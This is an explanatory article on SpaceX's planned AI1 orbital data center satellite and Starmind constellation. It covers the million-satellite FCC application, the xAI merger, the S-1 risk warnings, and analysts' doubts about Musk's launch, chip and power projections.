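# SpaceX's AI1 orbital data center satellite and the Gigasat factory

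## What an orbital data center is and how it is meant to work

AI1 is a satellite that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, plans to build as an orbital data center, a spacecraft that runs AI models on its own solar power and sends the results to Earth. Musk showed the design on 8 June 2026, days before SpaceX first sold shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) describes a 30-minute video with a rendering of the satellite and its specifications. SpaceX also announced Gigasat, a factory in Bastrop, Texas, where it expects to start making complete satellites by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11 million square foot Gigasat factory*. By 25 June the planned constellation had a name, Starmind, according to Wall's *Another 'Star' is born* (2026). No AI1 has flown, and Musk said on SpaceX's August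 earnings call that he expected the first launches in 2027, according to the company's transcript (SpaceX, 2026).

Other organizations have already tested the idea on a small scale in orbit. Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound* reports that in late 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a standard data center chip. China's Three-Body constellation has twelve working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model on them, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized prototype with four of its own AI chips to test whether data centers could one day operate in orbit, according to Maxwell's *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX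 Rocket* (2026). AI chips can therefore compute in space, though AI1 would be far larger than any of these satellites.

### Racks, training and inference

An AI data center on the ground is a building full of processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. It also houses memory, network switches, power equipment and a lot of cooling machinery. The basic unit is the rack, a cabinet of processors linked by connections fast enough for them to work as one computer. Current AI racks draw roughly 120 to 150 kilowatts. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, for example, joins 72 processor packages, and on the SpaceX call Musk described the AI1 payload as essentially an optimized version of it. One AI1 is therefore about one rack, plus the equipment needed to replace what the building and the power company provide on the ground.

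Data centers do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training means building a model from data. A large training run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results, so a slow connection anywhere delays the rest. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A single rack can often handle a request without communicating with other racks.

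This difference matters a lot in orbit, where each rack is a separate satellite. Forethought expects the limited bandwidth between satellites to confine orbital data centers to inference, at least early on.

*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an engineering analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, separates three kinds of orbital computing. In the first, a computer sits beside a sensor in space and processes its data, for instance by sorting through images so that the satellite has less to send down. In the second, the computer is part of a communications network that has to be in orbit anyway. In the third, it does general work for people on Earth, in direct competition with data centers on the ground. SpaceX has chosen the third, and its web page for the project, *Starmind*, advertises "low-cost, high-performance AI compute for Earth."

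### Kilowatts, gigawatts and terawatts

The industry measures computing capacity by the electric power that the chips draw, which is the rate at which they use energy. A rack that draws 120 kilowatts uses 120 kilowatt-hours of energy in an hour and a little more than a million in a year.

A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, enough for one very large data center site. SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June 2026, all of it on the ground, and expected to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. A terawatt is a thousand gigawatts. Turyshev cites an estimate that data centers in the United States together drew an average of 20.1 gigawatts in 2023, so a terawatt of AI computing would be about fifty times that.

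SpaceX lists AI1's average computing power as 120 kilowatts, with a peak of 150. At the average, a gigawatt would take about 8,300 satellites, and a terawatt more than eight million. SpaceX's long-term plan is for a million satellites, which Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts at 120 gigawatts.

(SpaceX's targets also come in gigawatts per year. That looks like a mistake, since a gigawatt is already a rate, but here it means the amount of new capacity that a factory builds or a rocket fleet launches in a year.)

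### One request, from sunlight to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarize a contract, and the chatbot's operator has rented computing capacity on an AI1. The request would presumably go up through Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, which had about 9,600 broadband satellites in orbit at the end of June. A Starlink satellite would receive the request by radio and pass it on by laser link, a narrow beam of light that carries data from one satellite to another, much as an optical fiber carries data on the ground.

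The AI1's solar panels turn sunlight into electric current. Power electronics adjust the voltage and feed the current to the chips, and batteries supply power whenever the satellite is in the Earth's shadow. The chips run the model and produce the summary one word or part of a word at a time.

The chips turn nearly all of the electricity they use into heat. At 120 kilowatts, that is as much heat as about eighty household space heaters produce. Data centers on the ground remove heat with moving air and evaporating water. In a vacuum there is no air to carry it away, so the satellite has to move the heat into large radiators, which are panels that emit it as infrared light. SpaceX presents this as an advantage because the satellite needs no chillers, cooling towers or fans, and says cooling takes about a tenth as much power as it does on the ground.

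The finished summary then goes by laser to Starlink, which sends it down to Ohio by ordinary radio. Starlink's lasers run between satellites, and Turyshev explicitly does not assume that they can also reach the ground. Because Starlink communicates with the customers, AI1 doesn't need the large phased-array antennas (flat panels that steer radio beams electronically) that a broadband satellite carries. TechSpot reports that SpaceX engineer Ian Dahl called AI1 simpler than a Starlink satellite for that reason.

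Summarizing a contract suits an orbital data center because it takes a lot of computing but sends only a few pages of text between orbit and the ground. Turyshev rates workloads by the number of bits that must cross that link for each unit of energy spent on computing, and a contract summary scores very low. A job that kept fetching large files from storage on Earth would score much higher, and could reach the link's capacity long before it used all the available chips.

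SpaceX already operates parts of this chain. Its Starlink satellites run on solar panels and communicate by laser, and Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said on the SpaceX call that test versions of the next Starlink model had connected through all their laser links on the latest Starship flight. SpaceX has not yet shown the middle of the chain in orbit, which is a full rack of AI chips with radiators big enough to keep it cool.

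### An orbit that follows the sunset

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. A satellite there circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half to two hours, and on most paths it spends up to about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. So a data center there would need enough batteries to run through each pass in the shadow, and enough extra solar panels to recharge them in sunlight.

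A dawn–dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids this problem. The satellite flies along the line between day and night, which circles the planet and passes near both poles. It is always above places where the sun is rising or setting, so the sun stays off to one side and the Earth almost never blocks it.

The Earth moves around the sun by about one degree a day, so the day–night line turns by the same amount, and an orbit that stayed fixed in space would pass through the Earth's shadow within months. But the Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the extra pull of the bulge slowly turns the orbit. If engineers choose the right tilt for the altitude, the orbit turns at the same rate as the day–night line and is called sun-synchronous. Many sun-synchronous orbits cross the equator at mid-morning or noon and go through shadow on every lap, so only the dawn–dusk kind comes close to the "continuous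 solar power" that SpaceX advertises. Even in a dawn–dusk orbit, the satellite passes through short eclipses for part of the year, and Turyshev includes batteries in the mass of an orbital data center.

The distance to the satellites doesn't slow the answer down much. 凤凰网's *震撼，马斯克联手老黄扔出星际大脑！AI算力中心射上天* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports Musk's estimate that the delay is only about 3 milliseconds, because the satellites would be 600 to 800 kilometers up and light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. That is right for a satellite directly overhead, but satellites that follow the day–night line are overhead only around dawn and dusk. From a place where the noon sun is directly overhead, the line is a quarter of the way around the world in every direction, about 10,000 kilometers, which light takes about 33 milliseconds to cover. The round trip would then take at least 67 milliseconds,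 plus any delay the relay satellites add. Someone waiting several seconds for a contract summary wouldn't notice, but it could matter for software that sends hundreds of short requests one after another.

### How much more sunlight a panel gets

A solar panel on the ground loses output to night, clouds, the atmosphere and low sun angles. A dawn–dusk orbit avoids nearly all of these losses. Forethought estimates that a panel there produces roughly 3 to 5 times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth.

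In Turyshev's base case, a megawatt of chips (1,000 kilowatts) in a sunny orbit needs about 5,640 square meters of solar panel. That area allows for panels weakening with age and for the power that the rest of the spacecraft uses. That is 177 watts of computing per square meter, or about 1,550 kilowatt-hours a year. Dividing by Forethought's ratio gives roughly 310 to 520 kilowatt-hours a year for the same square meter on the ground. These figures give only a rough sense of scale because they combine two studies with different methods.

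On these numbers, a rack drawing 120 kilowatts around the clock needs around 680 square meters of panel in orbit, a bit more than two and a half tennis courts, and 2,000 to 3,400 square meters on the ground. Forethought points out that a solar-powered data center off the grid also needs large batteries and backup generation to get through nights and bad weather. The ratio of 3 to 5 doesn't include this equipment, so it understates the advantage of orbit for a rack that runs continuously.

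However, the ratio compares solar panels in orbit with solar panels on Earth, and a data center on Earth can burn gas or buy power from the grid instead.

### The trade

Turyshev cites projections that the average load of US data centers will rise from 20.1 gigawatts in 2023 to between 37 and 66 gigawatts in 2028, or by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year. The bottleneck is often the grid connection, the transmission lines and the wait for equipment, more than the total amount of energy available. Forethought describes queues of several years to connect to the grid, and backlogs of several years for the gas turbines that companies buy to avoid the queue. Scientific American reports that local officials have also begun to object to new data centers that take up land and cooling water.

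Orbit is attractive partly because each panel produces more energy there, and partly because operators avoid the wait for a grid connection and a county building permit, neither of which a satellite needs. A satellite does need a license from the regulator that governs its radio signals. Turyshev calculates that carrying all of the projected US growth between 2023 and 2028 would take 170,000 to 461,000 working satellites of 100 kilowatts each, not counting spares.

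In exchange, the operator takes on problems that a data center on the ground doesn't have. Every kilogram has to be launched on a rocket, which is currently so expensive that the whole plan depends on Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, making launches much cheaper. Radiators add to the weight. Radiation can also corrupt calculations and damage chips. Benjamin Lee, a computer architect at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American that the hardware will need either shielding or software that corrects the errors.

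Chips fail routinely in ordinary data centers, where technicians replace them. Nobody can make repairs in orbit, so a failed chip is lost for good, and the panels and radiators that served it are partly wasted. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center would lose about 9 percent of its computing power each year to failures of all kinds. At that rate, about 62 percent of the original capacity would be left after five years, the assumed working life of a satellite, and the operator would have to keep launching replacements to maintain total capacity. Forethought says the actual rate of chip failure could be higher or lower.

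## October 2025 to May 2026: the license application, the xAI merger and the first satellite design

Several companies were working on orbital data centers before SpaceX, and others followed. Starcloud had its H100 satellite, and Google was working on Project Suncatcher. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied for permission to launch 51,600 data center satellites. Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* also mentions Kepler Communications and the start-up Orbital, which requested 100,000 satellites. In May 2026 Cowboy Space asked for up to 20,000, according to New Space Economy's *Cowboy Space Seeks FCC Approval for Stampede Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX requested a million satellites, almost six times the combined total for Blue Origin, Orbital and Cowboy Space.

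At the end of October 2025, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would build orbital data centers by scaling up its next model of Starlink satellite. Over the following weeks he estimated how much computing power Starship could lift in a year. In January 2026 he said at Davos that AI in space was a "no-brainer" and achievable within two to three years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*.

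### The application for a million satellites

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio, for permission to launch and operate up to one million satellites. They would fly between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up, in shells no more than 50 kilometers deep, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wrote the network would "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI." The company also promised near-constant solar power and low running costs, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* (2026).

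SpaceX also called the constellation a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization." The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by their energy use, and a level II civilization uses the entire output of its star. A million satellites of 100 kilowatts each would use about one part in four quadrillion of the Sun's output.

SpaceX wants to put some of the satellites in sun-synchronous orbits and the others in orbits at about 30 degrees to the equator. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its answer of 16 March to critics of the application, contains a sample layout with about 500,000 satellites in each kind of orbit. A satellite in a 30-degree orbit at these altitudes passes through the Earth's shadow on every lap, so half of the constellation in this layout would not get the continuous sunlight that is the main reason for going to orbit.

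In the same layout, each sun-synchronous ring holds more than 11,000 satellites flying in single file, only about 4 kilometers apart. SpaceX called the layout representative and soon changed it. In a 29 May letter to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) split each of these rings into two and added lower shells at 550 to 585 kilometers. It plans to fill the lower shells first, with up to about 200,000 satellites.

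FCC rules normally require the holder of such a license to deploy half of its satellites within six years and all of them within nine. Most holders must also post a bond that rises from $1 million to $5 million. The FCC introduced these requirements to stop companies from reserving frequencies without using them. SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* (2026), part of the application, asks for an exemption from both requirements. SpaceX argued that it couldn't reserve frequencies in this way, because its satellites would communicate by laser and use radio only as a backup, with no claim to protection from other users' signals. In the May letter, it said that no satellites would transmit by radio in normal operation. Starcloud asked for the same exemption and gave similar reasons.

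This argument seems reasonable as far as frequencies are concerned, but the exemption would also free SpaceX from a schedule it would have great trouble keeping. To launch half a million satellites in six years, SpaceX would have to launch more than 80,000 a year, and by March it had launched a little over 10,000 Starlink satellites in total.

Amazon, which is building a competing satellite network, asked the FCC to reject the application as speculative. In its petition, posted online by the American Astronomical Society (2026), Amazon complained that "virtually every design element remains unsettled." SpaceX answered that it operates the largest constellation in history and that Amazon was behind on its own deployment deadlines. It also found it odd that Amazon considered the plan both unlikely to happen and a threat to competition. These replies addressed SpaceX's record and Amazon's motives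 but did not clarify the design. The application gives a target of 100 kilowatts per ton but does not name any chips, according to Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC filings outline orbital AI data centers built on optical mesh*.

For a collision analysis in the May letter, SpaceX modeled a satellite with a mass of 3,000 kilograms and a total area of 800 square meters, including 100 for the body and radiator. If the other 700 square meters are solar panels, they would support about 124 kilowatts of computing at the output per square meter in Turyshev's base case, or only about 41 kilowatts per ton. SpaceX may have assumed a heavy satellite to be cautious, since heavier satellites take longer to fall out of orbit, and its panels may be better than Turyshev's. Still, to reach 100 kilowatts per ton, this satellite would need about 430 watts of computing per square meter of panel, or nearly a third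 of the sunlight that hits it.

### The merger with xAI

Three days after filing the application, SpaceX acquired xAI, the AI company that Musk founded in 2023. xAI makes the Grok chatbot and owns X. Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* reports that SpaceX paid in shares and valued xAI at $250 billion. Fortune reported a value of $1.25 trillion for the combined company.

Musk said the purpose of the merger was to move AI into space. In the announcement, which TechYes' *Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI and X* (2026) reproduces, he argued that even in the near term, the Earth cannot supply enough electricity for AI without hardship for communities and the environment. He called space "obviously the only way to scale" in the long term, because even a millionth of the Sun's energy is over a million times what civilization uses now. Chris Forrester's *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI* (2026) reports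 that Musk also estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years.

The long-term argument is hard to dispute, but it has little bearing on the next decade or two. Humanity uses roughly a ten-thousandth as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, so it is far from running out of energy on the ground. Musk's estimate that orbital data centers would become cheaper than those on the ground between early 2028 and early 2029 matters much more for the merger. In its share sale documents a few months later, SpaceX said it expected to begin deploying AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest. For Musk's estimate to come true, the satellites would have to become cheaper than data centers on the ground almost as soon as the first ones were in orbit.

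The merger also had a financial case. SpaceX's later accounts show that in 2025 its AI business, which came from xAI, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, while the business that includes Starlink had an operating profit of $4.4 billion. AI also accounted for $12.7 billion of the combined company's $20.7 billion in capital spending. AFP's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026) noted early signs of tension in funding for the AI industry, and Asplund points out that SpaceX's planned share sale gave xAI's investors a way to cash out.

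*SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition*, by the market research company Forrester, calls the combination of the application, the merger and the coming share sale "classic Musk valuation inflation." That is a guess about Musk's motives, and he may well believe in the plan. But xAI had good reason to want access to Starlink's profits whether or not orbital data centers ever work.

### AI Sat Mini and Terafab

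In March, Musk showed SpaceX's first design for the satellite, which he called AI Sat Mini. It had roughly 100 kilowatts of power, and its solar arrays spanned about 180 meters, compared with about 109 meters for the International Space Station. AI1, which replaced it in June, averages 120 kilowatts. SpaceX states 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1, down from the 100 kilowatts per ton it assumed in its application, so AI1 needs over 40 percent more mass per kilowatt.

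Alongside AI Sat Mini, Musk announced Terafab, a project with Tesla to manufacture AI chips. Its long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware each year. SpaceX's two big data center complexes in Memphis and nearby Southaven had about one gigawatt between them that spring, about a thousandth of that. Intel joined the project in April. The factory would be on a SpaceX campus in Texas and use Intel's 14A manufacturing process, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI*.

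SpaceX said it wanted to make its own chips because it expected a shortage as it built more satellites, and because it wanted chips designed for conditions in space. When it described the project, Terafab, to investors a few months later, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework, with no schedule, milestones or budget for any specific project. Neither Tesla nor Intel was obligated to stay. SpaceX also said it would keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware from other companies.

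### What SpaceX told investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company has to file an S-1, which describes its business and the risks to it. SpaceX first filed one confidentially, and Reuters published extracts in April in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). SpaceX released the public version on 20 May (Fortune, *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus*, 2026) and amended it on 1 June.

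SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) forecasts that deployment will begin "as early as 2028." It also gives a long-term goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing power a year, on satellites with more than 100 kilowatts per ton. SpaceX says this would take about a million tons of cargo and thousands of launches annually. A million tons is about 450 times the 2,213 tons SpaceX put into orbit in 2025. SpaceX designed the current version of Starship to carry 100 tons, and at that capacity a million tons would take 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day.

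This goal doesn't fit the license SpaceX asked for. Reaching 100 gigawatts would take about 830,000 satellites at 120 kilowatts each, so a single year of launches would nearly fill a constellation of a million. SpaceX would need much larger satellites or permission for more of them. The S-1 refers to "potentially millions of satellites" in its summary but "up to one million" in its section on risks.

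The risk section contains several warnings about orbital computing:

- **Starship.** SpaceX says that AI satellites at scale need a fully reusable Starship "to be economically compelling." Without one, it could still launch some early satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost. It did not expect Starship to start delivering payloads to orbit until the second half of 2026.
- **Chips.** Orbital computing at scale would take "significantly more" AI chips than SpaceX can currently get. It has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers, and if Terafab fails it may have no other source that is large enough.
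- **Lifetime.** SpaceX expects its satellites to wear out before the computers inside them, and it could not easily repair or upgrade those computers in orbit.
- **Viability.** The technology is unproven and "may not achieve commercial viability."

Reuters notes that US securities law requires such warnings and that they help protect companies from lawsuits. The warning about commercial viability is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX doubts its own plan, especially since the same sentence covers industry on the Moon and other planets. The warning about Starship is more informative because it concerns a condition that the business depends on, and outsiders will be able to see whether SpaceX meets it.

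Starcloud and the operators of China's Three-Body constellation had already run AI computing in orbit on a small scale. SpaceX's warning that neither it nor anyone else has ever done so, or tried to, is therefore true only of something as large as AI1.

SpaceX is much more confident elsewhere in the S-1. It says its experience with Starlink has already solved the hardest part of developing AI satellites, citing mass production, launch, network operations and laser links. These are real strengths, but Starlink has not shown that SpaceX can keep a full rack of AI chips cool and working in orbit for years, which is where the new satellites differ most from the old ones.

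### The doubts about launch costs and repairs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the idea of orbital data centers "ridiculous" in February, citing the cost of launches and the difficulty of fixing a broken chip in space. The research firm Gartner also published a skeptical report. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, later told Scientific American that more elaborate cooling systems give a satellite more ways to fail, and that even tiny failure rates become large problems at the scale Musk is planning. A 1 percent failure rate among a million satellites would leave 10,000 dead ones.

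In the S-1, SpaceX aims to use Starship to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which would bring it to $185 or less. The first version of its Falcon 9 rocket already achieved most of that reduction, at about $2,700 per kilogram by SpaceX's figures, but Starship would still have to be almost fifteen times cheaper than that rocket.

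SpaceX plans to test the computing hardware extensively on the ground, so that parts likely to fail early do so before launch. This should help, but it can't catch chips that fail after a year or two of heat and radiation. When hardware fails in orbit, the software that manages the Starlink fleet would move that hardware's work to other satellites. This would keep the service running for customers, but it wouldn't restore the lost computing power.

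## 8 June 2026: Musk's argument for a terawatt of AI compute in space

Musk made his fullest case for the plan on 8 June, in a 30-minute video with Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering. The host, Dan Huot, interviewed them at the company's plant in Bastrop. SpaceX was due to price its shares three days after the video, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. Huot was friendly and never challenged a number, so the video is a good guide to SpaceX's goals but not to whether it can achieve them.

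According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), Musk began with the Kardashev scale, the ranking of civilizations by energy use that SpaceX had already invoked in its license application. He said that the Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, and that most of this falls on oceans or near the poles, where it is hard to use. His goal is a "microsol," or a millionth of the Sun's output. He then said that SpaceX needs enormous quantities of mass in orbit, solar panels with radiators, and AI chips. Near the end he gave dates, which he cautioned were a best guess and not a promise.

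### The argument

Between the video and Musk's other statements since late 2025, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Demand for AI computing will grow faster than the Earth can add power for it.
2. A solar panel in the right orbit gets sunlight almost all the time.
3. AI satellites are simpler than the Starlink satellites that SpaceX already mass-produces.
4. Starship will make it cheap to put a huge mass into orbit.
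5. So within a few years, space will be the cheapest place to run AI.

The claim about sunlight is physically sound. SpaceX told investors that panels in space can generate more than five times as much energy as panels on the ground. That is a bit more than Forethought estimates, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio. A bigger problem is how many satellites can fit in the orbits that get this much sunlight. In *To Boldly Go*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) point out that dawn–dusk orbits occupy only a narrow part of low Earth orbit. They cite estimates that low Earth orbit as a whole has room for between 100,000 and a little over a million satellites.

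In Musk's engineering judgment, AI satellites are simpler than Starlink satellites because they don't need the same complex antennas. (TechSpot attributed this claim to Dahl, but the Singju Post transcript and a second transcript, *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026), attribute it to Musk.) He said SpaceX didn't consider the satellite "a super hard problem" compared with its other work. A week earlier, in its S-1, SpaceX had called orbital computing "an incredibly difficult technical challenge" that only SpaceX could solve at scale in the near term. Leaving out the antennas simplifies the design, but it doesn't help with cooling or repairs, which are the hard parts.

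The claim about Starship is a company target. Musk said that SpaceX currently puts about 2,500 tons a year into orbit and could probably reach a million tons a year in about three years. That would be a 400-fold increase, or more than sevenfold growth each year. He acknowledged that SpaceX had not yet achieved full reuse, which he hoped for later in 2026.

The conclusion about cost is a forecast that holds only if most of the other claims come true quickly. Nishball and colleagues don't expect orbital computing to match the cost of computing on the ground until around 2040, even with optimistic assumptions about technology and demand.

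### A million tons a year

In a post on 2 November 2025, Musk suggested that SpaceX could deploy about 100 gigawatts a year within four to five years, according to Amuse on X's *Earth Orbit Is the Next Data Center*. On 19 November he wrote that Starship should be able to deliver around 300 gigawatts a year and perhaps 500, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis* reports. In early December he returned to 100 gigawatts and explained his calculation. The post, quoted by Webull, starts from a "megaton" of satellites a year with 100 kilowatts per satellite, which gives 100 gigawatts only if each satellite weighs one ton.

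SpaceX's merger announcement has a clearer version, with 100 kilowatts per ton:

1,000,000 tons × 100 kilowatts per ton = 100,000,000 kilowatts = 100 gigawatts

The announcement also mentions "a path to launching 1 TW/year from Earth." *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) dates this version to October 2025, but the page it cites is the merger announcement, which came out on 2 February 2026. g-mork (2026) posted a link to it on the discussion site Hacker News that day. So the target of 100 gigawatts a year dates from the start of November 2025, and the tonnage arithmetic from December.

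The multiplication is correct, but both numbers are targets. SpaceX now states 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1. At that rate, a million tons a year would add 70 gigawatts, and 100 gigawatts would take about 1.43 million tons. SpaceX doesn't specify whether the 70-kilowatt figure is based on AI1's average power or its peak. If it is based on the 150-kilowatt peak, the satellite weighs about 2.1 tons and averages 56 kilowatts per ton, so 100 gigawatts of average computing power would take nearly 1.8 million tons.

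In both the December post and the merger announcement, Musk added that the satellites would need no maintenance. This is true in the sense that nobody would visit them, but maintaining the fleet would still require launching replacements. If a satellite lasts about five years, launching 100 gigawatts of capacity a year would bring the fleet to about 500 gigawatts, and every launch after that would only replace satellites that had worn out.

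### Tenfold growth every year

In the video, Musk said SpaceX would try to reach an annualized rate of about one gigawatt by the end of 2027 and then increase that rate tenfold each year. An annualized rate scales up the output of a short period to a full year, so SpaceX could reach the first target without having launched a whole gigawatt. He gave no date for reaching a terawatt, which he said would depend on progress in making chips. The satellite and tonnage figures below are calculated from AI1's average of 120 kilowatts and its stated 70 kilowatts per ton.

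| Target date | Yearly rate | AI1 satellites a year | Tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 gigawatt | 8,300 | 14,300 |
| End of 2028 | 10 gigawatts | 83,000 | 143,000 |
| End of 2029 | 100 gigawatts | 830,000 | 1.43 million |
| No date | 1 terawatt | 8.3 million | 14.3 million |

Even the mass in the first row is more than six times what SpaceX put into orbit in 2025. The number of satellites in the last row is several times the highest estimate of how many low Earth orbit can hold, so a terawatt a year would require much larger satellites or other orbits. It would also require launching more than 10 million tons a year, which Musk described on the August earnings call as Starship's probable ultimate capacity, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. Ten million tons of satellites would provide a terawatt only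 at the original 100 kilowatts per ton.

Musk's date for reaching 100 gigawatts a year has been fairly stable. He gave four to five years in November 2025, three to four in January and three and a half in June, which all mean 2029 or 2030. But his schedule has SpaceX already launching at a rate of a gigawatt a year by the start of 2028, which is the earliest date the S-1 gives for the first AI satellites. Van Berkel also quotes a warning in the S-1 that the timeline for 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine."

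In *America Unpacked #11*, Liao expects orbital computing to reach only a few gigawatts within five years, because SpaceX won't be able to launch enough mass.

### The Moon

Musk said SpaceX would have to build satellites on the Moon to get from one terawatt a year to a thousand. Factories there would make the solar panels and radiators, which account for most of a satellite's mass, while the chips could still come from Earth. A mass driver, which is essentially an electric motor laid out in a straight line, would launch the satellites into deep space without a rocket.

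The Moon has no atmosphere and a sixth of the Earth's gravity, and Fortune (2026) reports that launching from it takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to launch from Earth. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Scientific American that the idea wasn't ludicrous, and pointed to NASA's plan to complete a permanent lunar base by 2032.

Conditions on the Moon would make the engineering difficult. Matthews, an engineer who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and then at SpaceX, told Fortune about abrasive, electrically charged dust that clings to solar panels, and about temperatures that can range from −300 degrees Fahrenheit to above boiling on a single piece of equipment. In January Musk wrote that launching 100 terawatts a year from the Moon would take more than ten years, according to GMT8 Press' *Musk said that the number of AI satellites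 launched into space* (2026). By August he was telling investors that lunar factories would arrive "faster than you think." Both timelines are guesses, because nobody has manufactured anything on the Moon.

SpaceX has also been inconsistent about when it would need the Moon. In the video and the merger announcement, it would launch a terawatt a year from Earth and use the Moon to go beyond that. But in the S-1, SpaceX wrote that a lunar presence would "enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth." The S-1 version seems more realistic, given the 14 million tons a year in the table. Reaching a microsol at a thousand terawatts a year would take about 380,000 years, even if no satellite ever wore out.

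### More than the rest of the world is building

In February Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, if some of his predictions came true, SpaceX would launch more AI than everything else on Earth combined, Fortune (2026) reports. Forecasts of data center construction give a sense of how much that is. Nishball and colleagues estimate that total capacity outside China could rise from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030, an average increase of about 62 gigawatts a year. This figure is already optimistic, since it includes projects that nobody has announced yet. A forecast from the consulting firm McKinsey, reproduced by Van Berkel, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, also puts the yearly additions for AI in 2030 well below 100 gigawatts.

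So by the end of 2029, SpaceX would be adding computing power in orbit faster than everyone outside China would be adding it on the ground, even under an optimistic forecast. Such forecasts can be too low, but Musk himself said in the video that the industry seemed to be heading for around 100 gigawatts of AI chips a year. At that rate, SpaceX would have to buy every AI chip in the world to meet its target.

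Musk plans to make the chips at Terafab, the factory planned with Tesla. He said a terawatt a year would take about a billion large chips that draw a kilowatt each, plus a lot of memory. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a gigawatt of computing takes about 354,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. A terawatt a year would therefore take 21 times the entire output of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips. The most ambitious plan for Terafab is a million wafers a month. By the same calculation, that is enough for about 34 gigawatts a year, far short of a terawatt.

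### Is the Earth short of power?

Musk's case for orbit depends on a predicted shortage of electricity on Earth. In the February podcast, he argued that chip output is growing exponentially while electricity output outside China is essentially flat, according to Slashdot's *Musk Predicts SpaceX Will Launch More AI Compute Per Year*. If so, companies will soon have chips that they can't power. Some figures in the S-1 support this argument. US electricity generation grew by only 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, about half the rate in China.

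Those figures don't support this forecast very well. US generation was flat largely because demand was flat, so the period doesn't show how fast generation could grow if demand rose. Growth of 3 percent would add about 15 gigawatts of average output each year. Even somewhat slower growth could cover the US data center projections Turyshev cites, 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year, if data centers got most of the new output. Neither rate would come close to 100 gigawatts a year.

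Using the rough output per square meter from Turyshev and Forethought's figures, a terawatt of computing on the ground would need 17,000 to 28,000 square kilometers of solar panels. Even if the gaps between rows tripled that area, it would fit into about an eighth of Texas, so land isn't the obstacle to a terawatt either. Musk's point about oceans and poles matters for a microsol, which is hundreds of millions of times larger than a terawatt. He conceded in November 2025 that the Earth would not run out of energy first, and claimed that space would become cheaper long before it did.

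Nishball and colleagues make the best case against the premise. They compare it to the "peak oil" theory of the 1970s, which held that oil production was close to a hard limit. When oil became scarce, its price rose and companies drilled in more difficult places. Similarly, data center developers who can't get a grid connection can convert bitcoin mines and other sites that already have one. They can also generate power on site, mostly from gas, which Nishball and colleagues expect to supply half of new AI capacity by 2028, up from less than 7 percent in 2025. Manufacturers can also build more factories for turbines and transformers. The cost rises from $12–15 million per megawatt for a grid connection to more than $20 million, but the power doesn't run out.

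They also found that chips have become scarcer than power. They forecast that over the next few years, data centers will have tens of gigawatts more capacity than there are chips to fill it, which is the opposite of what Musk described. Putting data centers in orbit wouldn't ease the chip shortage, because they would need the same chips there as on the ground.

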